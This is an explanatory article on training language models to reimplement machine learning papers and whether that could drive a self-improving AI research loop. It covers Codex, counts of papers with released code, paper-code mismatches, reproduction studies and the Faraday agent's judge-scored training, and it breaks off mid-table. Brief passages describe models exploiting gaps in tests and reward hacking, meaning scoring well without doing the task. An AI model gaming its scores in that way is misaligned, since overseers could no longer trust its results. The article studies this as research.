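# Using language models to implement published papers, and whether this could start a self-improving loop

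## What the proposal says and where it came from

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. Its researchers describe their experiments in papers, and some also release a code repository, the set of files used to run the experiments. If a paper has no repository, anyone who wants to check or extend it must write the code again, which can take days or longer. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do part of that work. For instance, *Paper2Code* (2025) introduced a system that generates a whole repository from a machine learning paper.

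Language models are themselves a product of machine learning research, so a model that can turn papers into working experiments can also work on the methods that produce language models. That is the starting point of a proposal for how AI systems might improve themselves:

1. A model learns from paper-code pairs, meaning published papers together with the code that their authors released for them.
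2. The model implements papers that have no code.
3. The model writes down research ideas of its own, turns them into code and runs the experiments.
4. The results improve the next model, which goes through the cycle again with more skill.

If the last step works, the cycle becomes a self-improving loop: an AI system's research makes the next system better at research.

### What each step needs

Training a model on paper-code pairs requires many pairs in which the code does what the paper describes. The supply runs short if few authors release code, and when the code no longer matches the paper, the model learns to match a description with a program that does something else. The proposal could also do without this step more easily than any other. Early code models learned to program from public code that nobody had matched to papers, so training on pairs may only improve a skill that such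 a model already has.

Reproduction is any attempt to obtain a paper's results again. One form is a rerun, in which someone executes the authors' code. This requires installing the right software versions, finding the data and repairing whatever has broken since publication. Implementing a paper is another form, called reimplementation. Someone writes the code from the paper without using the authors' code, and so has to reconstruct every decision the authors made, including those they never wrote down, such as how they set the network's starting values or when they stopped training. A rerun can succeed even if the paper misdescribes what the code does. A reimplementation that reaches the same numbers is better evidence for the finding because it does not inherit the original bugs. But when a reimplementation fails, it is hard to tell whether the paper is wrong, the paper is incomplete, or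 the language model made a mistake.

A paper that comes without code has to be reimplemented, and two problems could undermine this step. The paper may leave out too much detail, or the model's apparent skill may be memory. If the original code was in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can reproduce it without working out the method from the text. A paper whose code never appeared anywhere avoids contamination, but leaves no original program to compare the new one with.

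Testing new ideas is harder still, because there are no published results to compare against. The model must choose a question worth the computing time and work out whether an odd result is a discovery or an error. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that already handles the mechanical part, implementing hundreds of model-generated ideas and running them in parallel. Models are weaker at choosing well what to test. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

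The results then have to reach the next model. If the experiments turn up a better way to train language models, developers might adopt it. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* studies two problems in language model training, chosen so that a good answer to either could go straight into a successor. Results might also serve as training material, since a model can learn from execution feedback, which comes from running an experiment rather than reading or judging a description of it. Either way, the step fails if the results are false, because an uncaught error becomes part of the next model's training method or training material. It also fails if the gains are real but too small to sustain another round, and this possibility is central to the arguments over whether such a loop would speed up or stall.

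### How a language model learns to program

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It generates text by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

A language model is first trained to predict text. The training program shows it real text and, at each position, applies a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows as *p* falls. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Since code is text, the same procedure teaches the model to continue a program. It doesn't check whether the program works, so a model trained on a lot of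 mediocre code becomes good at predicting mediocre code.

Fine-tuning continues this training on a narrower set of examples, such as code alone or code known to be correct. Training on paper-code pairs would usually be fine-tuning.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that scored higher. This suits code well because a computer can score a program by running unit tests, which feed it known inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. The method is only as good as the score, and if a test has a gap, the model will learn to exploit it. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check solutions, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.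 On that account, the training method that has worked best for implementing experiments is less suited to inventing them.

A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent is a language model that can also read and write files, run commands and respond to the results. The program around the model, called its harness, carries out the commands the model writes and passes the output back. This helps a great deal with research code, which almost never works the first time. An agent can run the code, read the error message, change a line and run it again, whereas a model without a harness has to get several hundred lines right without seeing any of them run.

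### From network diagrams to Codex

Researchers tried to generate code from papers before language models could program. Sethi, Sankaran and colleagues (2017), in *DLPaper2Code*, wanted to spare engineers the work of rebuilding deep learning systems, which use many-layered neural networks. They had noticed that most papers show the network's design in a figure or table, so their software ignored the prose and extracted only the figures and tables from a paper's PDF. A classifier picked out the ones that showed a network design. Image processing found the boxes and arrows in each diagram, and text recognition read the labels. The software then built an abstract graph of the network and used hand-written templates to translate it into code for Keras and Caffe, two software libraries of the time.

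The software produced designs for 5,000 papers, but nobody had correct versions to compare them with. The team therefore measured accuracy on 216,000 diagrams it had generated itself, for which it knew the right answers. The software found every layer and more than 93% of the connections in those diagrams. Figures from real papers were less orderly, and the team's classifier for telling network diagrams from other pictures scored about 86% on them, compared with above 99.9% on the generated diagrams. The team also built a website where visitors could rate and correct the 5,000 designs.

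Sethi and colleagues concluded that researchers "need not struggle any further in reproducing research papers in deep learning". That claim was far too strong. The software could not yet read settings such as layer sizes from the diagrams, and an experiment also depends on its data, training procedure and evaluation. Papers mostly describe these in the prose, which the software did not read at all. The method has not lasted, but when a model implements a paper that has no code, there is still no correct answer to compare the result with.

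In July 2021, OpenAI presented Codex, which could turn plain English into code, though only in small pieces. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how they fine-tuned models from OpenAI's GPT family on 159 gigabytes of Python code from 54 million public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. The largest model had 12 billion parameters. A version of Codex later powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types.

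To measure the model, the team wrote 164 short problems, each with a description of a function and a set of unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing ones, an early precaution against contamination. They scored the generated code by running it against the tests, and argued against the usual practice of scoring it by its resemblance to a reference solution. Two programs can look different and do the same thing, and in their data the resemblance scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

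With one try per problem Codex solved 28.8%, where the general-purpose GPT-3 solved none. With 100 samples per problem, counting a problem as solved if any sample passed, the figure rose to 70.2% (the paper's table of results has 72.3%). To estimate such rates the team drew *n* = 200 samples for each problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and computed

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

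averaged over all problems. Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked from the 200 all fail. Suppose 10 of the 200 samples pass. The problem then adds only 5% to the one-try score, but 99.9% to the hundred-try score. A model that is right one time in twenty looks nearly perfect, provided that something can recognise the right answer when it turns up.

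The proposal depends heavily on that proviso, and Chen and colleagues measured how much it matters. They fine-tuned another model, Codex-S, on functions known to be correct, and it solved 37.7% of the problems with one try. With 100 samples per problem and the unit tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. Without the tests, choosing the sample to which the model itself gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Most of the benefit of the extra samples therefore came from having a way to check them. A new research idea has no unit tests, so somebody has to supply a substitute.

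The team also reported that Codex had trouble with descriptions of long chains of operations. A paper's method section is often such a description, and Codex in 2021 was far from being able to implement one.

### The Codex Skeptic FAQ

Within weeks, people were suggesting that code models might contribute to their own development. In August 2021 Michaël Trazzi posted *The Codex Skeptic FAQ* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI. The post answered objections from Trazzi's programmer friends, most of whom expected no effect on their jobs any time soon. One objection was that such models bring full automation of coding no closer. Trazzi replied that the models already made the engineers who build them slightly more productive, for instance when working with an unfamiliar software library. Those engineers could then build better models, which would help them further. Trazzi wrote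 that forecasts of AI progress should include this "shorter loop between deep learning models and programmer productivity".

This loop is more modest than the one in the four steps. People still choose the problems and judge the results throughout, and the model saves them time. Commenters on the post questioned the difference between the two loops.

One commenter asked how much of a code model's improvement comes from better code and how much from better data, and doubted that adding Copilot's output to the training set would help Copilot much. Trazzi agreed that the generated code itself would add nothing, but thought it would be useful to know which suggestions programmers accepted. He also expected every round of cleaning data, training and adjusting the design to go "a tiny bit faster". The objection is sound for raw output, because a model that trains on its own unselected text mostly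 learns to predict what it would have written anyway, including the faults. Another comment pointed to a study in which 40% of Copilot's contributions in high-risk scenarios had security vulnerabilities. The objection is weaker if the output is filtered, for example by keeping only suggestions that programmers accept or code that passes tests. The gain from Codex to Codex-S shows that training on correct code helps, but not how far a model's own code could serve as that training data.

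The other objection, from a commenter, was that many things could make programmers more productive, such as better cognition-enhancing drugs, and it would be odd to say that each of them brings full automation closer. People who deny that language models lead to full automation mean that no improved version of these models will ever do the whole job, and a productivity gain does not refute that. Trazzi replied that nobody knew whether larger models of the same kind would suffice. The commenter then granted that enormous productivity gains from Codex would be a sign of automation to come, but mostly because they would suggest that Codex itself could improve enough to do the whole job, and hardly at all because OpenAI's programmers would be working faster.

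The commenter had the stronger argument, because the four-step proposal needs a model that can come close to replacing a researcher, at least from idea to result, rather than just helping one. But the more modest loop, in which models help with the research that improves them, now exists. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Codex was speeding up the research behind Codex. (Since May 2025 the name has also meant a coding agent, according to OpenAI's page for the paper by Chen and colleagues.) Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the codebase of Anthropic, the company that makes it, and that engineers there were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company gave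 that figure in September.

Volume of code is a poor measure of research, and Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet" (quoted in Scientific American). The agents have changed greatly since 2021. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

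## How many papers come with code

The first step of the proposal needs papers whose authors released their code, and estimates of how many exist differ more than threefold. For 2024 papers at the main machine learning conferences, where most important work in the field appears, one count found code for 19.5%, another for about half and a third for 69%. The counts differ mostly because one team looked for a link in the abstract, another opened the repositories, and the third relied on what authors wrote about their code.

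### Three counts for 2024

The lowest figure, 19.5%, comes from *Paper2Code*. It searched the abstracts of the 8,823 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, and found a GitHub link in 1,727 of them. Many authors put the link in a footnote or at the end of the paper instead, and the search missed those links as well as any code hosted elsewhere, so the figure is best read as a minimum.

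Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, went much further. They downloaded 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025, covering the same three conferences and two on computer vision, CVPR and ICCV. A program extracted every link from each paper, and a language model picked the one most likely to lead to the paper's own code. The program then tried to download that repository, and the model read its files to judge what they contained. For the three conferences that *Paper2Code* covered, their 2024 tables add up as follows:

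- The model picked out a likely code link in 84% of papers.
- The program could download a repository for 62%.
- The repository contained code for training or testing a model in 49%.

Some of the failed links were dead, and others had never led to the paper's code because the model had picked a link to a tool the paper mentioned. Some of the repositories that did download held only a short README, the file that introduces a project. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that it is easy to find repositories that have promised "code coming soon" for a year or more.

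The language model in this study was small, with 8 billion parameters. The team rewrote its instructions until its answers matched a human's on 100 papers, and reported that the remaining errors slightly overstated how much code there was. But agreement on the papers used for tuning is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on the other 55,000, and a wrongly chosen link makes a paper with code look like one without, so the 49% could be off by several points either way.

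The highest figure is from Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of 56,800 papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They asked it, among other things, whether each paper mentioned a link to its code. On 160 randomly chosen papers that the team had labelled by hand, the model scored above 90% for this question on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. But nobody followed the links, so a dead link or an empty repository counted as open code.

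The 69% also leaves out theoretical papers, which made up 6% of the total in 2024. If none of those had code, the share of all papers would be 65%, close to the 62% for which Hicsonmez and colleagues could download something. The two studies cover different conferences, so the figures may be close partly by chance. Still, they suggest that the two teams mostly agree on how many papers point to a repository, and that much of the remaining gap comes from repositories without usable code.

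A fourth count falls between the extremes. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position* (a different paper, on software engineering), found 3,474 working links to GitHub repositories in the full text of 2024 papers at the same three conferences, or about 39 for every 100 papers. For someone who wants to train a model on the code or run it, the best estimate is about half, which comes from the only one of these studies that checked the repositories for training and test code.

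Papers at machine learning conferences share code unusually often. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, searched papers on AI in healthcare for the names of code-hosting sites such as GitHub and Zenodo. Fewer than 20% of the papers from PubMed, the main database of medical research, mentioned one. The rate was higher at three specialist conferences, but even at one of those, at least 58% of recent papers had no code link in the main text. When the team checked 30 papers by hand, the keyword search had classified 87% of them correctly. Its errors happened to cancel out, so both methods gave a code-sharing rate of 23%.

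### The rise since 2014 and the reported fall in 2025

Coakley and colleagues applied one method to eleven years of papers, so the trend they found is more reliable than the percentages themselves. The share of empirical papers that include a link to code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Over those years the number of papers at these conferences grew tenfold, from 1,206 to 12,026 a year. Most of the papers that could be paired with code are therefore recent.

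Conference rules may have contributed little to the rise in code sharing. From 2019 on, four of the five conferences introduced checklists on which authors report what they have documented and shared. Coakley and colleagues compared the trends before and after for seven kinds of documentation at each conference, and the trend was steeper afterwards in only 15 of the 35 cases. Code sharing was already rising by about four percentage points a year before the first checklist.

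Hicsonmez and colleagues report that the rise has now reversed, with a "marked decline" at all five of their conferences in 2025. Their own tables support only part of this, and distinguishing between training code, test code and model weights helps show which part. Training code produces the model that the paper describes. Test code runs a finished model and measures how well it does. Model weights are the finished model, stored as the parameters learned in training. With only test code and weights, a reader can check the reported score but cannot see how the model was trained to reach it.

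The table shows the share of downloaded papers with each, calculated from the counts that Hicsonmez and colleagues published. ICCV takes place every two years, so its comparison starts in 2023.

| Conference | Training or test code | Training code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR, 2024 to 2025 | 46.3% → 44.1% | 43.3% → 38.7% | 29.3% → 26.0% |
| ICCV, 2023 to 2025 | 48.0% → 41.0% | 46.1% → 35.0% | 30.1% → 25.4% |
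| ICLR, 2024 to 2025 | 53.0% → 53.0% | 49.3% → 46.6% | 21.9% → 22.6% |
| ICML, 2024 to 2025 | 44.1% → 44.4% | 40.5% → 39.4% | 15.7% → 15.9% |
| NeurIPS, 2024 to 2025 | 51.0% → 49.3% | 47.2% → 36.4% | 21.0% → 16.7% |

The share of papers with any code rose slightly at ICML, stayed level at ICLR and fell at the other three conferences. The share with training code fell at all five, by one percentage point at ICML and by about eleven at NeurIPS and ICCV.

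The table's 2025 total for NeurIPS, 2,608 papers with training or test code, is probably too high. It lists 1,927 papers with training code and 2,079 with test code, so only 1,398 of the 2,608 had both, or 54%. At the other four conferences that year, the figure was between 81% and 85%. If NeurIPS were like the others, its total would be about 2,200, and the share of papers with any code would have dropped from 51% to about 42%.

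At NeurIPS, 41% of the links the model picked in 2025 could not be downloaded, up from 25% in 2024. Almost every NeurIPS paper in those two years contained some link, while nearly 700 had none in 2023, so the model had more irrelevant links to choose from. Failed downloads cannot explain the whole fall in training code, because the share of repositories with training code also fell at every conference among those that did download, from 72% to 68% at ICML and from 83% to 65% at ICCV.

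Late release might explain the fall in training code. Authors often publish a repository first and fill it later, and the two largest drops were at the conferences held last, ICCV in October 2025 and NeurIPS in December. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked up citation counts in January 2026. If they downloaded the repositories at around the same time, NeurIPS authors had only a few weeks after the conference to upload their code. A recount of the same papers a year later would show whether authors are sharing less or only sharing late.

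### The supply of pairs

Hicsonmez and colleagues downloaded 55,377 papers from five conferences, covering 2021 to 2025. Adding up their tables gives 25,376 papers (46%) with training or test code. Training code was available for 23,046 papers and model weights for 11,656. Correcting the doubtful NeurIPS figure would lower the 25,376 by about 400, leaving roughly 25,000 papers with code. The worldwide supply is larger, since this count leaves out all other conferences, journals, unpublished preprints and everything before 2021.

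*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) measured 276 papers together with their code and found a median of about 57,000 tokens per pair, most of it code. At that length, 25,000 pairs would provide about 1.4 billion tokens of training text. The true total is probably higher, because a quarter of the measured pairs had more than 100,000 tokens. For comparison, Codex's 159 gigabytes of Python are about 40 to 50 billion tokens, at three or four characters per token.

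The pairs are therefore far too few to teach a model to program from scratch, but plenty to fine-tune one that already can. Such a model has probably seen much of the code before, so the new information in a pair is how the paper's description corresponds to the program. Developers also have to hold back some pairs from training so that they can test the model fairly.

Licensing restricts the use of some paper-code pairs. Wolter and Veeramacheneni found that only about half of the repositories linked from ICML papers had a licence. Without one, GitHub's terms let the public view and copy a project within the site but allow no other use. Wolter and Veeramacheneni do not address the legal question of whether training a model counts as such a use, but a cautious developer might exclude the unlicensed half.

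Published code is harder to run than to read. At ICML in 2024, about 39% of repositories included one of the two standard files that list the software an experiment depends on, and automated tests were rare. These gaps matter little for fine-tuning but are a problem for reinforcement learning, because most research repositories come with neither a ready-made environment nor a test.

Papers with code are also not a random sample of research. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that they had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without code. Code may attract citations, or researchers may share code more often when their papers are stronger. If the second explanation is right, a model trained on papers with code learns from better-than-average work, and the papers without code that it then has to implement will differ from those it was trained on.

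Finding papers with code has also become harder. For years the obvious starting point was Papers with Code, a free website that listed papers with their code and ranked methods by their results. Meta, which owned it, closed it in July 2025. Codesota, a company that hopes to replace the site, reports in *Papers with Code* (2026) that the address now leads to a list of trending papers run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, and that the rankings are gone. Coursera reports that the old data is still publicly available, but it stops in 2025.

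In a June 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, Niels Rogge of Hugging Face described an ongoing revival in which AI agents read papers and rebuild the rankings while he checks the results. He had so far covered only prominent papers. Until a full index exists, anyone who wants recent pairs of papers and code has to extract them from the papers, as Hicsonmez and colleagues did, and will get the same kinds of errors.

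### Code that differs from its paper

The code released with a paper can also do something other than what the paper describes, which counting repositories won't reveal. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected such cases from problems that users reported on GitHub and from 171 papers in which researchers had tried to reproduce someone else's work. They checked each report against the paper and the code, and confirmed 92 mismatches from 72 papers.

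They sorted the mismatches into three types. In 55% of cases, the code did something different from the text. For example, one paper adjusts a network's layers using two computed values but doesn't mention that its code first squeezes both into the range between 0 and 1. In the other cases, the code contained an important step missing from the paper, or the paper described a step missing from the code. They did not count ordinary bugs or settings that a user can change to match the paper. About half of the mismatches concerned the main algorithm or the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

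These types should affect training differently. A model that learns from code with extra steps may usefully pick up what researchers tend to do without writing it down. If the code omits a step, the model learns to skip part of the description, which a reimplementation must avoid.

*Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) examined the causes in bioinformatics. One team had mistakenly uploaded an earlier version of its code, which lacked a component of the loss described in the paper. Other authors had released trained models and processed data but not the code that produced them, perhaps because they did not consider it essential. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a less innocent practice they have encountered in computer vision, where authors raise a score with tricks at test time, such as combining several models, and barely mention them in the paper or leave them out of the code.

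The frequency of mismatches is uncertain because Baumgärtner and Gurevych gathered reported cases rather than auditing a random sample. The 171 reproduction papers yielded 50 confirmed mismatches, so reproducers found confirmed mismatches in at most 29% of the original papers. The real rate could be well above that, since reproducers do not notice every mismatch.

A developer also can't rely on a language model to filter out pairs where the code doesn't match the paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked for a list of mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the real ones. A detector at that level would leave more than half of the known kinds of mismatch in the training set, though stronger models released since then may do better.

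### What code is worth to a person

Human attempts to reproduce papers suggest how much is lost when a paper has no code. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, took 30 of the most cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and set aside eight that needed data or hardware they could not get. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the remaining 22, using the original code and data where both were available and writing the code themselves where only the data was available.

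Six of the seven papers with code and data were reproduced, five fully and one partly. Of the fifteen with data alone, five were reproduced, one fully and four partly. For the other ten, five attempts gave results that disagreed with the paper and five gave no result.

The gap is large, but the sample is very small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 49% to 97% for papers with code and from 15% to 58% for papers without. The standard for success was also lenient. A paper counted as fully reproduced if every experiment the team completed agreed with the original, even if the team left others unfinished. The team completed all the experiments for only three papers, none of which had code. For one of the five papers counted as fully reproduced, it completed only one experiment out of ten.

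Their explanation for the gap is convincing within those limits. More than half of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously, and even messy code resolves such ambiguities. Poorly documented or incomplete code did not seem to hurt, but problems with the data did, such as when the online version differed from the one in the paper or the part used for testing was not specified.

Coakley and colleagues used these results to estimate how much of AI research can be reproduced. In 2024, 64% of empirical papers offered both code and open data and 27% offered open data only, so they calculated

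0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64%,

up from 28% in 2014. The two rates come from 22 papers, none later than 2016, and the calculation treats a link as if it were working code. Simple reruns have often gone worse. Gundersen and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which researchers ran published code and could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of the work they selected. The 64% is probably too optimistic.

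*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports the largest test of reimplementation, in which one person tried to implement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). Success generally meant confirming at least three quarters of a paper's claims. Raff's success rate was nearly twice that of Gundersen and colleagues for papers without code, but Raff had no 40-hour limit, and one paper took four and a half years of on-and-off work. Raff also chose papers out of personal interest, and some of the methods were so well known that lecture notes could fill the gaps. The success rate for an unfamiliar paper in a fixed amount of time is likely to be lower.

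Raff recorded 26 features of each paper to see which were linked to success. Papers that needed fewer readings before the code was complete did best, and it also helped if authors stated their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference. Raff never looked at that code, so this result doesn't measure how useful it is to someone who uses it. It does suggest that authors who share code write papers about as complete as other people's. If so, pairs of papers and code may be a fair guide to how much detail a paper without code leaves out, even though papers with and without code differ in citations.

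Help from authors was associated with a much larger difference in success. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and managed to reimplement 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Motivation may explain some of the gap, since a reply encourages a person to keep trying. But the gap also fits the idea that many failures come from a few missing details, which authors could supply in an email but a model working from the paper alone has to guess.

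Computing power was another barrier. Raff had access to a computing cluster, a large group of linked machines, but never managed to reproduce a paper that required one. Many experiments on training large language models also require a cluster.

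## Training a model to reproduce papers

A language model can learn from published papers by imitation or by practice. Imitation trains the model to assign higher probability to a paper's code when given the paper. With practice, the model attempts reproductions and learns from their scores through reinforcement learning. The four-step proposal begins with imitation, using paper-code pairs, but researchers have tested practice far more thoroughly.

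The most direct test is *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Inherent, an AI company, trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from papers. Faraday outscored agents built on two leading models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The significance of this result depends on the judge that awarded the scores, because Faraday was trained throughout to score well with judges of the same kind.

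### Imitating the authors' code

Imitation uses the same penalty as ordinary text prediction. If the authors' repository consists of the tokens *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*_T, training lowers

*L* = −Σ log *P*(*c*_t | paper, *c*₁, …, *c*_(t−1)),

where the sum runs over all *T* tokens. The only difference from ordinary training on code is that the paper comes first, so the model can use the description to predict the program. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses an objective of this form for a related task. The model reads a research goal and two competing ideas, and learns to predict a written argument followed by a verdict on which idea will do better.

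Galactica, which Meta released in 2022, was an early attempt to train one model on both papers and research code (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022). Its corpus held 106 billion tokens of scientific text, including 88 billion from papers and 7 billion from code. The code came from academic repositories in the Papers with Code index, excluding those without a licence or copyright file. The team suggested that such a model might link papers with code, but their corpus counted the two as separate documents, which is different from training a model to predict a repository from its own paper. Galactica kept improving when trained repeatedly on the same tokens. This helps the case for imitation, because a developer with only about 25,000 pairs could probably train on them several times.

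Models trained on matched papers and code are still hard to find. *Paper To Code*, by the Hugging Face user PeytonT, describes a small model trained to predict code snippets from method sections. It used at most 4,000 examples, each cut to 512 tokens of paper and 256 tokens of code. A typical full pair is about 57,000 tokens long, so each example held roughly a paragraph or two of the paper and a short function. The page gives no test results. Systems such as *Paper2Code* prompt general-purpose models instead of training one on such pairs.

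The penalty counts every token equally, even though a few tokens can decide whether an experiment works. Suppose a repository has 50,000 tokens and the average penalty is 0.5, for a total of 25,000. If the model gives the right learning rate a probability of only 10%, that adds 2.3 to the total, or about 0.01%. Getting the learning rate right therefore barely lowers the penalty, while matching the file layout, comments and import statements can lower it much more. The penalty also falls on correct programs that look different from the original code. Chen and colleagues rejected resemblance as a test of Codex for the same reason.

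Imitation also copies any faults in the authors' code. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Inherent's announcement of its study, points out that papers leave out the negative results that led to the published one. Repositories mostly leave them out too, since they contain only the version that the authors kept. A model trained on finished code sees no crashed runs or abandoned settings, so it gets no examples of how to recover from them.

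Some evidence from ordinary programming supports these doubts. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, found that instruction data without feedback from running code brought modest gains on the problems written for Codex and consistently did worse than other data on another benchmark. The survey describes imitation as good at reproducing the style of a dataset, and recommends reinforcement learning where a test can check whether the program is correct.

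### Imitating the process instead

One way to supply the missing failures is to train on recorded attempts rather than finished repositories. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) uses a strong "teacher" model to generate machine learning tasks based on real datasets and debug them to remove those that make no sense. Agents then attempt the tasks, and the developers train another model on filtered records of their work. These records include error messages and repairs, which published repositories leave out. But the trained model learns from what existing agents can already do, and the filter has to separate good work from bad without a published result for comparison.

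Imitation can also prepare a model for practice. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* found that reinforcement learning alone led to incomplete reasoning and to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. The researchers therefore had the model first imitate a small set of written arguments. Faraday's training skipped this stage and went straight to practice with an ordinary language model.

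A model can also practise planning research without running experiments. *PaperGym* (2026) turned papers into 20,000 tasks in which a model writes a research plan and is scored on criteria drawn from the paper. After training on these tasks, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the far larger Kimi K2.6 on an outside test of research questions. This kind of practice takes few resources because nobody has to carry out the plans, but for the same reason the score doesn't measure whether a plan would have worked. Falck and colleagues instead had their agent run the experiments.

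### From a paper to a practice task

Their set of tasks, Replica, contains 310 figures from 100 well-known papers. For each figure, the agent receives the caption and the paper with that figure blacked out, and has to reproduce the figure by running its own experiments. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the preparation. It searched each paper for plots of results, located their edges and checked its own work. A program then permanently removed the figure from the PDF. The team inspected every task by hand and discarded flawed ones, such as those where part of the figure was still visible. Each paper yielded between 1 and 13 tasks, with a median of 2.

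The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers published between 1990 and 2026. The team held back 68 tasks for testing, all from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry, materials research and weather forecasting. Faraday was not trained on any papers from these fields, so these tasks test whether its skills carry over to another kind of research.

An agent has 60 minutes and one seventh of an H200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Many of the original experiments needed far more. For these, the agent is instructed to run the most faithful smaller version, with a smaller model or fewer training steps, and explain in writing what it changed. It may use the internet and ordinary software libraries, but may not download the original paper or use code written for it, so it has to reimplement the method. It must also decide which part of the experiment the claim depends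 on, so that scaling down does not remove the effect in the figure.

Faraday is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. It plans the experiments and reads the results, but its instructions forbid it to write code, so it sends that work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex ran GPT-5.5 in the final stage of training and in the evaluation. Falck and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-5.5 has about 5 trillion parameters, which would make it nearly 200 times as large as Faraday. In training, Faraday learned how to direct Codex's work, while Codex stayed the same.

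### The judge and its rubric

A program cannot check a reproduction the way unit tests check a function, because a scaled-down experiment will not match the published numbers and an agent could copy the figure without running anything. Falck and colleagues therefore used a model judge, a language model that grades each attempt against a rubric.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate rubric for every figure. It did not see the figure itself, so that the criteria would concern the paper's claim rather than details such as axis ranges. Each rubric covers five dimensions:

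- how closely the new figure resembles the original;
- how well the results support the paper's claim;
- whether the code implements and tests what the paper describes;
- how well the agent used its time and computing power;
- whether it followed the rules and reported its work honestly.

The rubrics are specific. One covers a figure that compares two versions of an LSTM, a type of neural network with a memory, only one of which has extra connections to its internal gates. An agent that trains only one version scores 0 on the third dimension, and one that trains both but leaves out some of the extra connections scores about 0.5. An agent gets full marks if it builds both correctly and tests them at several settings, even with fewer repetitions than in the paper.

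The judge, Codex with GPT-5.5, had ten minutes to examine the agent's files, the full record of its actions and the original figure, and could rerun the code. Using the rubric, which Faraday was not given, it scored each dimension between 0 and 1, and the average was the attempt's score.

Two gradings of the same attempt can differ, and in training this noise has the same effect as a real difference in quality. The team therefore averaged three independent gradings per attempt in the last part of training. A simpler judge, which used the same instructions for every task, needed eight gradings per attempt to match the rubric judge's noise level with three.

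### How eight scores change the model

Faraday's training followed a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. Many earlier methods trained a second network to predict how well an attempt should go, and compared the actual score with the prediction. GRPO has the model make several attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the resulting number, called the advantage, as

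*A*_i = (*r*_i − mean of all *r*) / standard deviation of all *r*,

where *r*_i is the score of attempt *i*. A positive advantage means that training makes the tokens of that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Falck and colleagues used eight attempts per task and changed the comparison slightly, comparing each score with the average of the other seven. *Back to Basics* (2024) recommends this approach, called leave-one-out, for language models. Suppose the eight attempts at one figure score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Without the best attempt, the average is 3.1 / 7 ≈ 0.44, so that attempt's leave-one-out advantage is 0.9 − 0.44 ≈ 0.46.

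| Score | Number of attempts | Standard GRPO advantage | Leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | +2.0 | +0.46 |
| 0.7 | 1 | +1.0 | +0.23 |
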